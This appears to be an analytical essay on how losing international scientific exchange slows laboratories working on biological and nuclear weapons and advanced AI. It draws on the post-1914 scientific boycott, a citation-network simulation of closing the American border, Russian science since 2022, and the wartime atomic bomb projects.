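# How far cutting off international exchange slows laboratories that develop biological weapons, nuclear weapons and advanced AI

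## What a laboratory loses when exchange stops, and how to count the delay

International exchange in science is the movement of papers, data, people, equipment and informal advice across borders. Governments have often interfered with it by boycotting the scientists of defeated enemies, banning exports, refusing visas and closing off entire weapons projects. Isolation is the loss of most or all of this exchange, whether outsiders impose it or the people in charge of a laboratory choose it for secrecy. Isolated laboratories have usually kept working, but more slowly. The delay is the extra calendar time a project takes because of isolation. Its length has long been a question for atomic and biological weapons, and is now one for advanced AI too.

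The question of how to count delay arises because several proposals for handling dangerous technology aim to gain time. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the possibility that at some level of technology the devastation of civilization becomes extremely likely unless states acquire far stronger powers of policing and global governance. He thinks a general restriction on technological development is hopeless, since it would require something close to an end of invention everywhere. He is more favorable to a narrower policy, which he calls differential technological development. Governments, funders and researchers would slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that the protection arrives before the danger or soon after it. This policy makes sense even if every possible technology will arrive eventually, because the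 order and the dates still matter.

Bostrom considers withholding information a weaker tool. He imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found a way for anyone to set off a nuclear explosion with common materials. Szilard would have wanted his colleagues to stop publishing, but few would have listened unless he explained why, and explaining would have spread the secret further. Even if nobody talked, scientists elsewhere would have reached the same result on their own, which is called independent rediscovery. Bostrom concludes that censorship is "at best a stopgap measure".

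A stopgap's value depends on how long it lasts and what people do in the meantime. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, Michael Aaron Dennis argues that a weapons programme short of know-how will fail more often early on, cost more and take longer, and that diplomats can use the extra time. But delay also postpones whatever good a technology would do. Bostrom seems to have shifted somewhat on this point, if Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) is right to describe his recent working paper on the timing of superintelligence as a case for cautious acceleration.

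### What exchange supplies

Exchange brings a laboratory written results, tacit knowledge, trained people, equipment and outside correction of its errors. These tend to come together, but a government can stop one without the others, and each loss affects the laboratory differently.

Written results are explicit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) gives the usual definitions. Explicit knowledge is information or instructions that people can put into words or symbols, and can therefore store, copy and pass on in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is skill and judgement that nobody has put into that form, and perhaps nobody could. People learn it by doing the work or by working beside someone who can already do it, so it is hard to transfer to another laboratory without sending a person who has it.

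Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, the first successful type of circular particle accelerator, but Dennis writes that physicists elsewhere often found they could not build one without one of Lawrence's students. Merle Tuve, among the best experimentalists of the 1930s, hired a Berkeley graduate to make sure his own cyclotron in Washington would succeed. When the United States opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its designers had access to all the explicit knowledge of the first laboratory, Los Alamos, yet their first two tests failed. Dennis attributes this partly to missing tacit knowledge, but he also notes that the newcomers insisted on doing things differently from Los Alamos, so the failures cannot be attributed only to the limits of what documents can convey.

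The tacit share of a technique can shrink over time. When the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, was new, each laboratory relied on the one technician who could make it work. Manufacturers later built much of that skill into a machine, and a user now needs little more than training on it. What a laboratory loses when it is cut off from its field therefore depends on whether manufacturers have already built the skill into equipment. Scholars disagree about whether a lack of tacit knowledge can block a weapons programme or only slow it.

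Trained people carry both kinds of knowledge, and replacing them is slow. By Dennis's account, the American weapons laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and even at the height of the Cold War the country had only about 50 people at that level. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, finds that successful nuclear states almost never recruit foreigners for significant work. Instead, they send their own scientists to foreign laboratories while the programme is young, then bring them home to teach others. South Africa, for example, had five laboratory heads who had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, doesn't fit this pattern well. As the mathematician Norbert Wiener pointed out in *Communication, Secrecy, and Social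 Policy*, it drew on the Dane Niels Bohr, the Italian Enrico Fermi and the Hungarian Szilard. He thought only the emergency of Nazism could have assembled such a group. If Carrigan is right about the other programmes, closing the border after the students have come home delays a programme much less than closing it before they leave.

Equipment can partly replace skill. In a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi observed that later nuclear programmes could sometimes buy key machines that the pioneers had to make. Even the most successful buyers, notably Iraq, needed time to learn to run them.

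Outside correction is the easiest of the five to overlook, because a laboratory may not notice that it is missing. A task force on secrecy set up by the Defense Science Board (1970), a panel of scientists advising the Pentagon, warned that classification can do more harm than good at home "by stifling critical discussion and review". Its members included Edward Teller, a principal figure in developing the American hydrogen bomb. The task force also reported that highly classified laboratories were struggling to recruit the most capable people, and that isolation from scientific peers was making their work worse. These were the judgements of experienced people, and the task force did not measure the effect.

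A laboratory needs hardly any exchange to get a feasibility signal, which is evidence that a thing can be done and so justifies spending on it. Before 1945 no one had such evidence for the atomic bomb. Dennis writes that the American armed services took little interest in a fission weapon, and that Vannevar Bush, who ran American defence research, set up three successive committees of the National Academy of Sciences. Bush went back to President Roosevelt for approval of a full-scale effort only after the third committee reported that a bomb was possible within a reasonable time. After Hiroshima no government had to establish first that a bomb was possible. Wiener held that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already "some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer". The figure is rhetorical, but the Defense Science Board agreed with the substance, writing that nobody had ever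 managed to keep secret a truly important discovery, such as the fact that an atomic bomb works.

### Imposed isolation and chosen secrecy

Isolation imposed from outside mainly stops what comes in. A country under an embargo may lose machines, visas and invitations while its scientists remain free to publish and to talk to one another. When a laboratory chooses secrecy, its staff can still read foreign journals and buy foreign instruments, but they give up the freedom to tell anyone what they are working on. They then lose much of the advice they used to receive, because colleagues cannot help with a problem they have never heard about.

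Secrecy can also isolate a laboratory from others in its own country. During the Second World War, an equation of a type that Wiener had helped to solve turned up in his own work and in at least two unrelated American military projects. He knew it was bound to appear in one of them, and a little consultation would have told him about the other. Because the projects were in different places and had different levels of secrecy, each team had to find the solution independently. Wiener estimated that this caused a delay of six months to a year, "and probably considerably more", and took many years of expensive labour. He thought an enemy would have had to make very valuable use of the work to do as much damage as the secrecy did. This account rests on one man's recollection, though he was well placed to judge.

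The Defense Science Board made a similar argument for whole industries. It held that the American lead in microwave electronics and computing grew greatly after the government released its wartime research in 1946, and that reactor development accelerated after declassification in the mid-1950s. Neither example has a comparison case, and both fields were attracting money anyway. The board advised leaving most research open and classifying work near the blueprint and production stage, where the knowledge resembles a company's trade secrets.

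Complete isolation is rare. In most historical cases, a laboratory loses only part of its exchange, such as visitors but not journals, or machines but not people. An isolated laboratory may also benefit from leakage, meaning knowledge that still reaches it through spying, old publications, recruits or finished products.

### Counting the delay

A simple model helps to compare such cases. Let C be the construction time that exchange does not affect, such as the years needed to put up a plant. Let L be the time the research would take with normal exchange. Let p be research speed under isolation, meaning research progress per year in isolation divided by progress per year with exchange. The total time T is then

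T = C + L/p

With exchange, p equals 1 and the project takes C + L years. The delay is the difference between the two totals:

Delay = L(1/p − 1)

Suppose C is 2 years and L is 4 years, so the project would take 6 years with exchange. These figures are hypothetical.

| Research speed (p) | Research time (years) | Whole project (years) | Delay (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 0.4 |
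| 0.7 | 5.7 | 7.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.3 | 13.3 | 15.3 | 9.3 |

Research that runs 30% slower takes 43% longer, and the gap between those percentages widens as p falls. In this example, lowering p from 0.9 to 0.7 adds about 1.3 years, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 adds more than 5. Estimates of delay are therefore least reliable when isolation is most severe, because a small error in p then changes the estimate a lot.

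Construction time does not change the length of the delay, but it affects how much the delay matters. A delay of 1.7 years is a large addition to a 6-year project and a modest one to a project that spends 15 years building its plant. If exchange stops when half the research is complete, the delay is half as long. If exchange stops for D years and resumes before the research ends, the laboratory loses D(1 − p) years. At p = 0.7, two years of isolation therefore delay it by a little over seven months.

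Few measurements of p exist. *Frontier knowledge and scientific production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) provides some of the best evidence on lost research output, drawn from a boycott of scientists.

### What the formula omits

Real projects start building before their research is finished. If the two run entirely in parallel, the total time is the longer of construction time, C, and research time, L/p. With 6 years of construction and 4 of research, a research speed of 0.7 then causes no delay, because the research still finishes before the construction. At 0.5 the delay is two years, instead of the four it would be if construction followed research. Overlap can also hinder a project, as when researchers have to wait for material that only the finished plant can supply.

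Leakage shortens L. In the first example, a leak that spares the laboratory one year's worth of open research saves it 1.4 years at p = 0.7, cutting the delay from 1.7 years to about 0.3. Bostrom, relying on the historian David Holloway, writes that without its spies the Soviet Union would have needed only another year or two to build its first atomic bomb. Estimates of how soon secrets leak are guesses. The Defense Science Board supposed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, and advised against counting on more than one year for anything vital. Stolen papers may also be less useful than they appear. Wiener doubted that an enemy shut out of the informal talk around a secret project could have judged its results or used them.

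A dead end is harder to represent with a single value of p, which describes work that moves forward at a steady rate. A group that trusts a wrong result may make no progress for years if no outsider is there to object. During that time p is zero, and the delay grows without limit until somebody inside finds the mistake. Two equally isolated laboratories could therefore finish many years apart.

If a country can neither import nor make a piece of equipment, C must include the time needed to create an industry that can make it. If creating that industry proves impossible, the project does not finish in its original form.

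Nobody knows L beforehand either. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy, but Mackenzie and Spinardi write that the laboratory ended up with several thousand staff. In the formula, time also starts on the day a project begins. A feasibility signal has much of its effect before that day, by persuading a government to begin at all, so a rival's success can bring forward the date of a bomb without changing T.

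Which of these terms matters most depends on the technology. An atomic bomb requires fissile material, which takes large and expensive plant to produce, so C is long and a shortage of imported equipment can matter more than a shortage of papers. Biological weapons programmes have generally needed less plant, and their progress has depended more on the skill of small numbers of people, so p and who trained whom matter more. Advanced AI depends on compute, the computing power used to train, test and run models, which comes mostly from chips that few countries can make. Researchers also use compute for their experiments, so a chip shortage both lengthens C and lowers p. But much of the field's knowledge already exists as code and papers. Finished products can also cross borders as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware, and this has no close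 parallel in nuclear history.

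## The scientific boycott after 1914 and simulations of a closed border today

Science became steadily more international in the half-century before 1914. The leading nations founded an International Association of Academies in 1899, and the Royal Society in London coordinated a catalogue of nearly every scientific paper. The First World War stopped most of this cooperation and divided scientists into an Allied camp, which included Britain, France, Italy and later the United States, and a Central camp led by Germany and Austria-Hungary. Iaria and colleagues note that German scientists had won more than 40% of the prewar Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, so the Allies lost contact with the strongest scientific country. The Germans lost contact with Britain and France, which had won about 35% between them.

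Scientists themselves were partly responsible for the break. In October 1914, 93 German intellectuals, including 14 Nobel laureates in science, signed a manifesto supporting Germany's military actions in Belgium. The British chemist William Ramsay responded in *Nature* by calling for restrictions on German science after the war. Prominent chemists on both sides worked on poison gas. Shortly before the armistice, Allied scientists declared that they could not resume personal relations with their enemies. More than 200 of them later founded the International Research Council, whose statutes excluded the former Central Powers. In 1922, scientists from neutral countries proposed admitting the Germans and Austrians, but the Allied majority refused. The council ended the boycott in June 1926.

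The boycott never completely cut off scientific exchange, and American scientists could still read German work after a delay. Harvard's librarians stamped each journal issue on the day it arrived, and Iaria and colleagues used the stamps to measure how long foreign journals took to get there. Before the war, a German journal of analytical chemistry reached Harvard about 26 days after publication. In 1917 it took about 500 days, in 1919 about 150, and between 1921 and 1923 still about 100. The British journal *Nature* slowed only from 10 days to 27.

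Meetings took longer to recover. Organisers shut German scientists out of every international conference in 1919 and still shut them out of about half in 1925. At the Solvay conferences, small gatherings of the world's leading physicists, 9 of the 24 participants in 1911 came from Central countries, but none did in 1921 or 1924. Albert Einstein, the only German the organisers invited, declined both times, the second time because they had excluded his colleagues.

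### What scientists stopped citing

Iaria and colleagues examined the references in 35,126 papers from leading journals between 1905 and 1930 to find out how much knowledge still crossed between the camps. They sorted each paper's references to work from the previous five years by whether that work came from the author's own country, a foreign country in the same camp, or the other camp. After 1914 the other camp's share fell by 0.22 relative to the home share, a drop equal to about 85% of the other camp's prewar share.

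The 85% fall is measured relative to the home share, so it includes the rise in citations to home research and overstates the drop in citations to enemy research. Since the three shares add up to one, the published estimates imply that the enemy camp's share roughly halved, from about 0.26 before the war to about 0.14 on average afterwards, with a low of about 0.07 around the end of the war.

Scientists more likely cited fewer recent enemy papers because they did not know about them than because they were hostile. Hostile scientists should also have cited fewer of the enemy's prewar papers, which their libraries already held, but Iaria and colleagues found no such drop for foreign research published between 1903 and 1913. The results barely changed when they excluded chemists, whom the other side resented most because of poison gas. The prewar comparison does not rule out hostility, since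 a hostile scientist might still have felt obliged to cite a prewar classic while ignoring a minor new paper.

The two camps also began to study different things. Iaria and colleagues used a program that measures how similar two paper titles are in meaning, even when they share no words. After 1914, similarity to papers from the other camp fell by about half a standard deviation relative to similarity to papers from home. Papers by scientists in neutral countries showed neither this change nor the fall in citations.

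### What they stopped producing

Iaria and colleagues studied the effect of isolation by comparing fields that had relied on foreign research to different degrees. Comparing scientific output before and after 1914 would show little about isolation, because the war disrupted everyone. They defined frontier research as the top 1% of papers in each field, ranked by citations received to date. Before the war, 32% of the frontier papers that American biochemists cited came from the other camp, chiefly Germany, compared with 6% for American biologists. Both groups lived in the same country through the same war, so if access to German research mattered, the biochemists' output should have suffered more.

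Scientists who had relied on research from the other camp lost output. In a sample of 8,734 scientists who held university posts by 1914, the estimates imply that American biochemists published about 30% fewer papers a year than they would have if their output had changed in line with the biologists'. A more detailed calculation gives 33%, or 0.15 papers a year. Physicists in Italy had relied on the other camp more than almost anyone, and their estimated loss was 55%, compared with a field that had cited only frontier research from home. Scientists who had relied on foreign countries within their own camp also seem to have lost output, but the estimated effect is about half as large and could be due to chance.

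The losses were concentrated among scientists who had depended on the best foreign work. For the same degree of prewar reliance, losing access to the top 1% of papers reduced output at least twice as much as losing access to the top 3% or 5%. A small amount of leakage might therefore make up for much of the loss if it included the right papers. But Iaria and colleagues identified the top 1% using a century of later citations, which scientists in 1920 did not have. *The importance of frontier knowledge for the generation of ideas*, a VoxEU summary of the study, argues that recognising frontier work takes skills that are hard to acquire without guidance from leading scientists, so open access to journals would only partly solve the problem.

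The more important work also suffered. Among scientists in fields like American biochemistry, the yearly chance of publishing a paper that led to a Nobel nomination fell by about 0.001, roughly its entire prewar level, though such papers were so rare that the estimate is rough. These scientists also introduced fewer new technical terms, and fewer that later appeared in American patents. One example of such a term is "magnetron", which came from a 1923 physics paper and appeared in 997 of these patents. Scientists with above-median output lost 5 to 15 times as many papers as the rest, but the less productive half lost more relative to their prewar output.

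### Lost knowledge or wartime disruption?

The war might have hurt biochemists more than biologists for reasons unrelated to German journals. Iaria and colleagues tried to rule this out in several ways. They compared scientists only with others in the same field, camp and year, so that anything that affected, say, all Allied chemists in 1917 would cancel out. They adjusted for each country's war deaths and for fighting on its territory. They also checked more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who relied on foreign research had not died in unusual numbers. The results changed little when they left out chemists, or when they counted only papers in journals from the author's own camp, in case enemy journals had stopped accepting papers from the other side.

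The results held up in all of these checks, but some comparisons are not very precise. When frontier research is defined as the top 1%, the loss for scientists who relied on the enemy camp is not clearly different from the loss for those who relied on foreign allies. In an analysis of American scientists alone, which removes most of the direct effects of fighting, the break in 1914 narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

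The loss also lasted puzzlingly long. By 1927, German journals were reaching Harvard almost as quickly as before the war, and German scientists were back at most conferences. Yet the scientists who had relied on the other camp had not regained their relative position by 1930, when the data end. Perhaps they had missed too much to catch up quickly or had trained fewer students in the meantime, or perhaps their fields were declining for some other reason. If isolation caused the lasting loss, its effects continue after exchange resumes, and the simple delay formula, which assumes that research returns to full speed at once, underestimates the delay.

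### Deleting the links across the American border

*Global Science Sustains U.S. Innovation* (Esposito, 2026) uses a computer simulation built on citations to estimate how a closed border would affect American technology today.

Esposito started with 499,763 well-cited papers that acknowledged funding from the National Science Foundation (NSF), a main funder of basic research in the United States. He traced which later papers cited them, which papers cited those, and so on until he reached a patent, keeping the shortest route when a paper had several. About 72% of these papers led to a patent this way, typically in three steps and after an average of about eight years.

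He assigned each paper to the country of its last author. American scientists wrote 83% of the papers at the start of these paths, and American inventors held about 62% of the patents at the end, but foreign scientists wrote 56% of the papers in between. The gene-editing technology CRISPR followed this pattern. It built on American work on genome databases. Researchers in Spain, France and the Netherlands then developed many of the central ideas, and American laboratories turned them into patents.

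Esposito simulated barriers at the border by randomly deleting citations that cross it, in steps of 10%. After each step, he looked for the shortest remaining route between each NSF-funded paper and a patent, and counted the path as lost if there was none. He also calculated what he calls innovation productivity, the number of paths that end in American patents divided by the number of American papers in the middle of those paths. It measures roughly how much the United States gets out of each piece of research it has to do itself.

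| Cross-border citations deleted | Paths ending in US patents | Paths ending in foreign patents | US innovation productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −11% | −7% | −9% |
| 100% | −16% | −64% | −50% |

The first half of the deletions thus lowers productivity by 9%, and the second half lowers it by another 41 percentage points. Part of the reason is that research needs only one surviving route to reach a patent. Suppose a piece of American research can reach a patent through any of five equally good foreign papers. Deleting half of the links at random breaks all five routes only about 3% of the time, while deleting 90% breaks them all 59% of the time. The example is hypothetical, but it shows why a half-open border can preserve much of the benefit of an open one.

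Under full closure, American scientists must also write every intermediate paper on the paths to American patents. With an open border, they write about 55% of them. Raising that share to 100% would cut productivity by about 45% even if the paths stayed the same length. The average path also lengthens from 2.98 steps to 3.63, because paths have to go around foreign papers. Most of the 50% loss therefore comes from Americans having to do work that foreigners did before.

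Completed American paths fall by only 16% because the United States does so much research that most paths can be rerouted through other domestic work. A small country has fewer alternatives. In the same simulation, Israel loses 83% of its completed paths when the American border closes, even though its other borders do not change.

Work still under way does worse. Esposito estimated that about 100,000 NSF-funded papers had not led to a patent by 2021 but eventually would. Under full closure, the number ending in American patents falls from 61,407 to 39,118, a drop of 36% (the paper's text says 39%, which does not match these totals). He attributes the drop partly to closure stranding many lines of work abroad, since about half were in foreign hands at the time. Full closure also cuts American productivity in AI-related technology by more than half in the long run, so that field shows no special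 resilience.

The simulation leaves out adaptation. Scientists who lost foreign colleagues would look for new ones at home, and funders would move money into the gaps, so the actual loss could be smaller. But the simulation may also underestimate the loss. It reroutes blocked paths through American papers that exist because their authors read foreign research, and after a few decades behind a closed border, some of those papers would never have been written. It also treats a single citation as enough to carry an idea, although a laboratory may need a visitor or a machine before it can use what it has read.

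### Russian science since 2022

Russia has been partly closed to scientific exchange since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, after which sanctions and political pressure reduced its scientists' access to Western equipment and partners. In *Frontlines and faultlines*, Ding (2026) tracked 887,624 scholars at Russian institutions through their publications up to 2023.

Between 2021 and 2023, the number of scholars publishing from Russia in a given year fell by more than 60,000. Only about 5,500 scholars were first recorded as permanent departures in 2023, so emigration explains a small part of the drop. The drop probably exaggerates the damage. Ding counted only people who had published before 2014, so retirements reduce the total every year and no newcomers replace them. Recent papers may also have been slow to reach the database. Ding cites a 2025 estimate by Lovakov that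 Russia's net loss through migration is about 0.8% of its active scholars a year. At that rate, it would take about 13 years to lose a tenth of them.

The change in partners is clearer. In 2013, countries in Western and Northern Europe accounted for about 41% of the international collaborations of scholars who remained in Russia. Their share fell to 35% in 2021 and 30% in 2023, dropping nearly as much in those last two years as in the previous eight. Over the whole decade, the share of East and Southeast Asia, mainly China, rose from 5% to 13%, and the share of West and Central Asia rose from 2% to 7%. These are shares of the collaborations that still took place, and the total may have changed too. They suggest that Russian scientists replaced at least some of the exchange they had lost, but they cannot show whether new partners in Kazakhstan or China supplied the same things as old ones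 in Germany.

Ding also found that scholars who remained in Russia published less in nuclear physics, plasma physics and parts of materials science, and more on food security and economic development. Ding attributes this to restricted access to instruments, components, reagents and software, and to a shift in government priorities towards replacing imports. Restricted access is a plausible cause because several of the declining fields depend on specialised equipment, but the study did not measure access to equipment directly. Scholars who had left Russia also published less in some fields, which points to other causes. Ding warns against reading the results as definitive causal effects.

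None of this measures the speed of research in Russia. The data include only two calendar years from 2022 onwards, and many papers published in 2022 described work finished before the invasion. The boycott study suggests the effects could also outlast the restrictions by some years.

### From lost output to years of delay

The delay formula, L(1/p − 1), can convert the losses from the boycott and the simulation into years of delay if we assume that research speed falls by the same percentage as output. For example, 30% fewer papers means p = 0.7. The table shows the delays for two hypothetical projects, one that needs 4 years of research and one that needs 10.

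| Measured or simulated loss | p | Delay on 4 years of research | Delay on 10 years of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9%: half of US cross-border citations deleted | 0.91 | 0.4 years | 1.0 year |
| 30%: US biochemists against biologists | 0.70 | 1.7 years | 4.3 years |
| 50%: all US cross-border citations deleted | 0.50 | 4.0 years | 10.0 years |
| 55%: Italian physicists | 0.45 | 4.9 years | 12.2 years |

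These delays assume that isolation lasts until the research is finished. The split between the camps lasted about 12 years, from August 1914 to June 1926. At p = 0.7, a research programme that ran throughout would have lost about 3.6 years of progress. If the slower pace continued until 1930, as the estimates suggest, the loss would have been closer to 5 years.

The 30% figure probably understates what full isolation would have done to the biochemists. Before the war, 56% of the frontier papers they cited came from the United States and another 12% from its future allies, and they kept access to most of this work. The biologists they were compared with had also used some German research, so the boycott hurt them slightly too. On the other hand, the biochemists were individual professors, and nobody was trying to make up for their losses. A government that wanted one particular result could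 have hired more people.

Extra staff matter even more for the 50% figure. In Esposito's simulation, closing the border means that the United States must do about twice as much of its own research for each completed path. If the country could double its number of researchers without any loss of quality, the work would cost much more but take no longer. The 4-year delay in the table applies to a laboratory that cannot expand. Even a rich government might struggle to double a small group of specialists quickly, so for most programmes the delay would presumably be between zero and 4 years.

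Neither study measures weapons work directly. Iaria and colleagues compared groups of university scientists who chose their own topics and published their findings. Esposito rearranged citations that led to commercial patents. A weapons laboratory usually has a fixed goal and priority for its country's money and people, so losing foreign papers should slow it less. Secrecy has the opposite effect, because it also cuts a laboratory off from colleagues at home, whom the American biochemists could still consult.

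The boycott cut scientists off from the newest papers, but they still had the older ones. A weapons project may therefore lose less than 30% of its speed if its essential science was published before the border closed. A project that still needs a breakthrough could lose much more, judging by how Nobel-level work nearly disappeared among the scientists most exposed to the boycott.

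## Atomic bomb projects kept apart by war and secrecy, 1939 to 1949

In December 1938, the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that a uranium atom can split in two when a neutron hits it. This process, called fission, releases an enormous amount of energy for the weight of uranium. Hahn published the discovery almost at once, so physicists in every major country knew about it about eight months before the Second World War began. The United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union each tried to use fission to build a bomb. They started from the same published science but had very different access to one another's later results.

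Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, describes the five bomb projects as something of a natural experiment. Five projects are too few to separate the effects of isolation from those of money, talent and war damage. But historians know in unusual detail when each project reached each result and which results it got wrong, so comparing the projects shows how isolation affected particular ideas.

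### Szilard's campaign to stop publication

Leo Szilard worried about the publication of nuclear research for years before anyone discovered fission. He had conceived of a chain reaction in 1933, in which each atomic reaction sets off more than one other. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs his campaign to restrict publication from letters and telegrams. In 1935 he proposed to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists were cool towards the idea because they found scientific secrecy alien and thought his chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind.

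The discovery of fission made a chain reaction much more plausible. It would work if each splitting atom released enough neutrons to split others. Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on the question secret, but Fermi replied, "Nuts!"

On 2 February 1939 Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a strong group in Paris. As he recalled in *The Intellectual Migration*, he suggested that British, French and American physicists discuss the matter privately and publish nothing if a chain reaction looked possible. He wrote that he might follow up with a cable. When weeks passed without one, the French assumed he had dropped the idea. Meanwhile, Fermi had also written to Joliot-Curie, mentioning his work on fission but not secrecy.

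In March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons, which the Columbia physicists had also found independently. Szilard and Edward Teller wanted to hold back the Columbia papers, and Fermi, outvoted two to one, agreed to ask the journal to wait.

Szilard and the Austrian physicist Victor Weisskopf then cabled Paris with a more careful plan. Physicists would still send their papers to journals to prove who had been first, but the journals would not print them until it was clearly safe. In the meantime, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts, which would keep research moving among friendly countries but not beyond them. Two prominent British physicists promised support, as did a rival American group in Washington. Niels Bohr went along, although he doubted that anyone could keep such results from military experts.

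Joliot-Curie's team called the proposal reasonable but too late, and on 7 April they cabled that they would publish. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists, and his team thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. They wanted money to develop nuclear power and feared losing it if others published first. They also doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact, especially one whose only known backers were two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Even if the pact held, they expected copies of the papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union. And they had heard that an American news service had already reported on the Washington group's work, which they wrongly took to be the same discovery.

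The next French paper, published on 22 April, put the number of neutrons released per fission at between three and four. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. Physicists in Germany sent two separate letters to the authorities. According to Ord, German officials held a secret meeting on fission within a week and started a project in the war office. Weart believes that Szilard's scheme had come very close to succeeding.

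Successful secrecy would probably have gained months rather than years. Within about a week of fission becoming public, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer had each worked out that a chain reaction was possible in theory. The idea was so close to the published science that nobody could have kept it secret for long. Confirming it by measurement was harder, and only the Paris and Columbia groups were attempting this in early 1939, so silence from both would have left other countries unsure for a while. But physicists in Berlin and Moscow had read the same paper on fission and had good reason to attempt the measurement too.

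### The American physicists censor themselves

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American journals continued to publish on it. The US government did not want to act as censor, and as late as April 1940 an admiral attending its uranium committee suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

Szilard had already withheld his own paper on reactors, devices that sustain a controlled chain reaction. He also suggested paying young physicists who gave up publications, since they had reputations to make. Later that spring Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson showed that graphite, a form of carbon, would be suitable for slowing the neutrons in a reactor. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the result secret. Fermi lost his temper, but agreed after George Pegram, a senior colleague, made the same request. In May, Louis Turner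 of Princeton sent Szilard a draft paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element that could itself undergo fission. The element, plutonium, later provided an easier route to a bomb than separating out the rare form of uranium. Turner agreed to delay publication.

In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published their discovery of neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, because they had not seen the connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. By then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was persuading journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them, and he promised authors eventual publication with the original date. Within weeks his committee controlled everything that American physicists published on fission, about a year and a half before the United States entered the war.

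Weart suggests that publishing the graphite result might conceivably have changed the course of the war, because German scientists later measured graphite wrongly and gave up on it. Ord is less certain. Soviet physicists published a correct assessment of graphite in the leading American physics journal in 1940, and the Germans seem not to have noticed. The Soviets overlooked the neptunium paper for three years, until their spies drew attention to plutonium. A paper by Fermi, who had just won the Nobel Prize, would have had a better chance of being read. Still, important results appeared in a prominent journal without helping the projects that needed them, because nobody on those projects knew what to look for.

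### What each project found alone, and what it got wrong

Independent rediscovery was common. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1934, a year after Szilard. According to Weart, physicists in America, France, Germany and the Soviet Union all concluded between June 1939 and February 1940 that a reactor would work if they could find the right material to slow the neutrons. The idea of using plutonium in a bomb came to the Americans in May 1940, the Germans in July 1940 and the British in early 1941. The Soviet Academy of Sciences set up a uranium committee in April 1940, about half a year after the American one. *Russian Manhattan Project*, a *Time* article on a study by the research organisation RAND, says the Soviets did not take the idea from the American committee. The study found Soviet nuclear physics of 1939 and 1940 as advanced as any country's.

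For ideas that followed from published science, isolation usually delayed a project by less than a year. The exception was the Soviet Union, which overlooked plutonium until 1943.

Mistakes lasted much longer. Ord writes that both Britain and Germany measured graphite incorrectly and ruled it out for reactors, although it worked. The measurement was not especially difficult, but once a team had an answer, it had no reason to check it again. The Americans later told the British about the error, but no one told the Germans, who never found it themselves. Germany relied instead on heavy water, a rare form of water made mainly at one plant in Norway, which the Germans captured and the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. Weart instead attributes Britain's rejection of graphite to the influence of scientists who had escaped from France and preferred heavy water.

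For about two years the Americans had in mind a kind of uranium bomb, until British scientists told them in 1941 that it would fizzle. Soviet physicists wrongly concluded in 1940 that a reactor could not run on natural uranium, which seemed to put reactors out of reach. When they learned from spies in 1943 that the Americans and British were working on such reactors, they went back to the problem and solved it almost immediately.

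| Project | Results received from other projects | Main error or obstacle | Position in 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | British reports from 1941, British scientists from 1943 | Unworkable type of uranium bomb, until Britain corrected it | Bombs used in August |
| Britain | French refugees' work, American results | Rejected graphite, until the Americans corrected it | Joined with the American project |
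| Germany | Almost none after 1940 | Rejected graphite, never corrected | No working reactor |
| Japan | Little, as far as historians know | Shortage of uranium | No bomb |
| Soviet Union | Stolen reports from 1941 | Thought natural uranium useless in a reactor, until 1943 | Research under way, large plants still to build |

The American error lasted about two years, the Soviet one about three, and the German error over graphite more than four. Foreigners supplied the correction in the American, British and Soviet cases, but in the Soviet case they did so without their own governments' consent. The Germans corrected one mistake themselves, a poor reactor layout, but only in February 1945, a few weeks before Allied troops arrived. For most of the war, the German physicists worked at a normal pace on an inferior approach.

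Exchange did not remove every error, because teams could not correct each other when they had all made the same mistake. American, British and Soviet teams all abandoned the centrifuge as a way of separating uranium. After the war, small groups in the United States and the Soviet Union made it work with fairly minor changes, and it turned out to be far more efficient than the wartime methods.

### From a neglected committee to 125,000 workers

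The American project took 6.5 years from the discovery of fission to a working bomb, and for the first 3.5 years it was small. President Roosevelt set up a uranium committee in October 1939, after a letter from Szilard and Albert Einstein. According to Ord, the committee was badly run and short of money.

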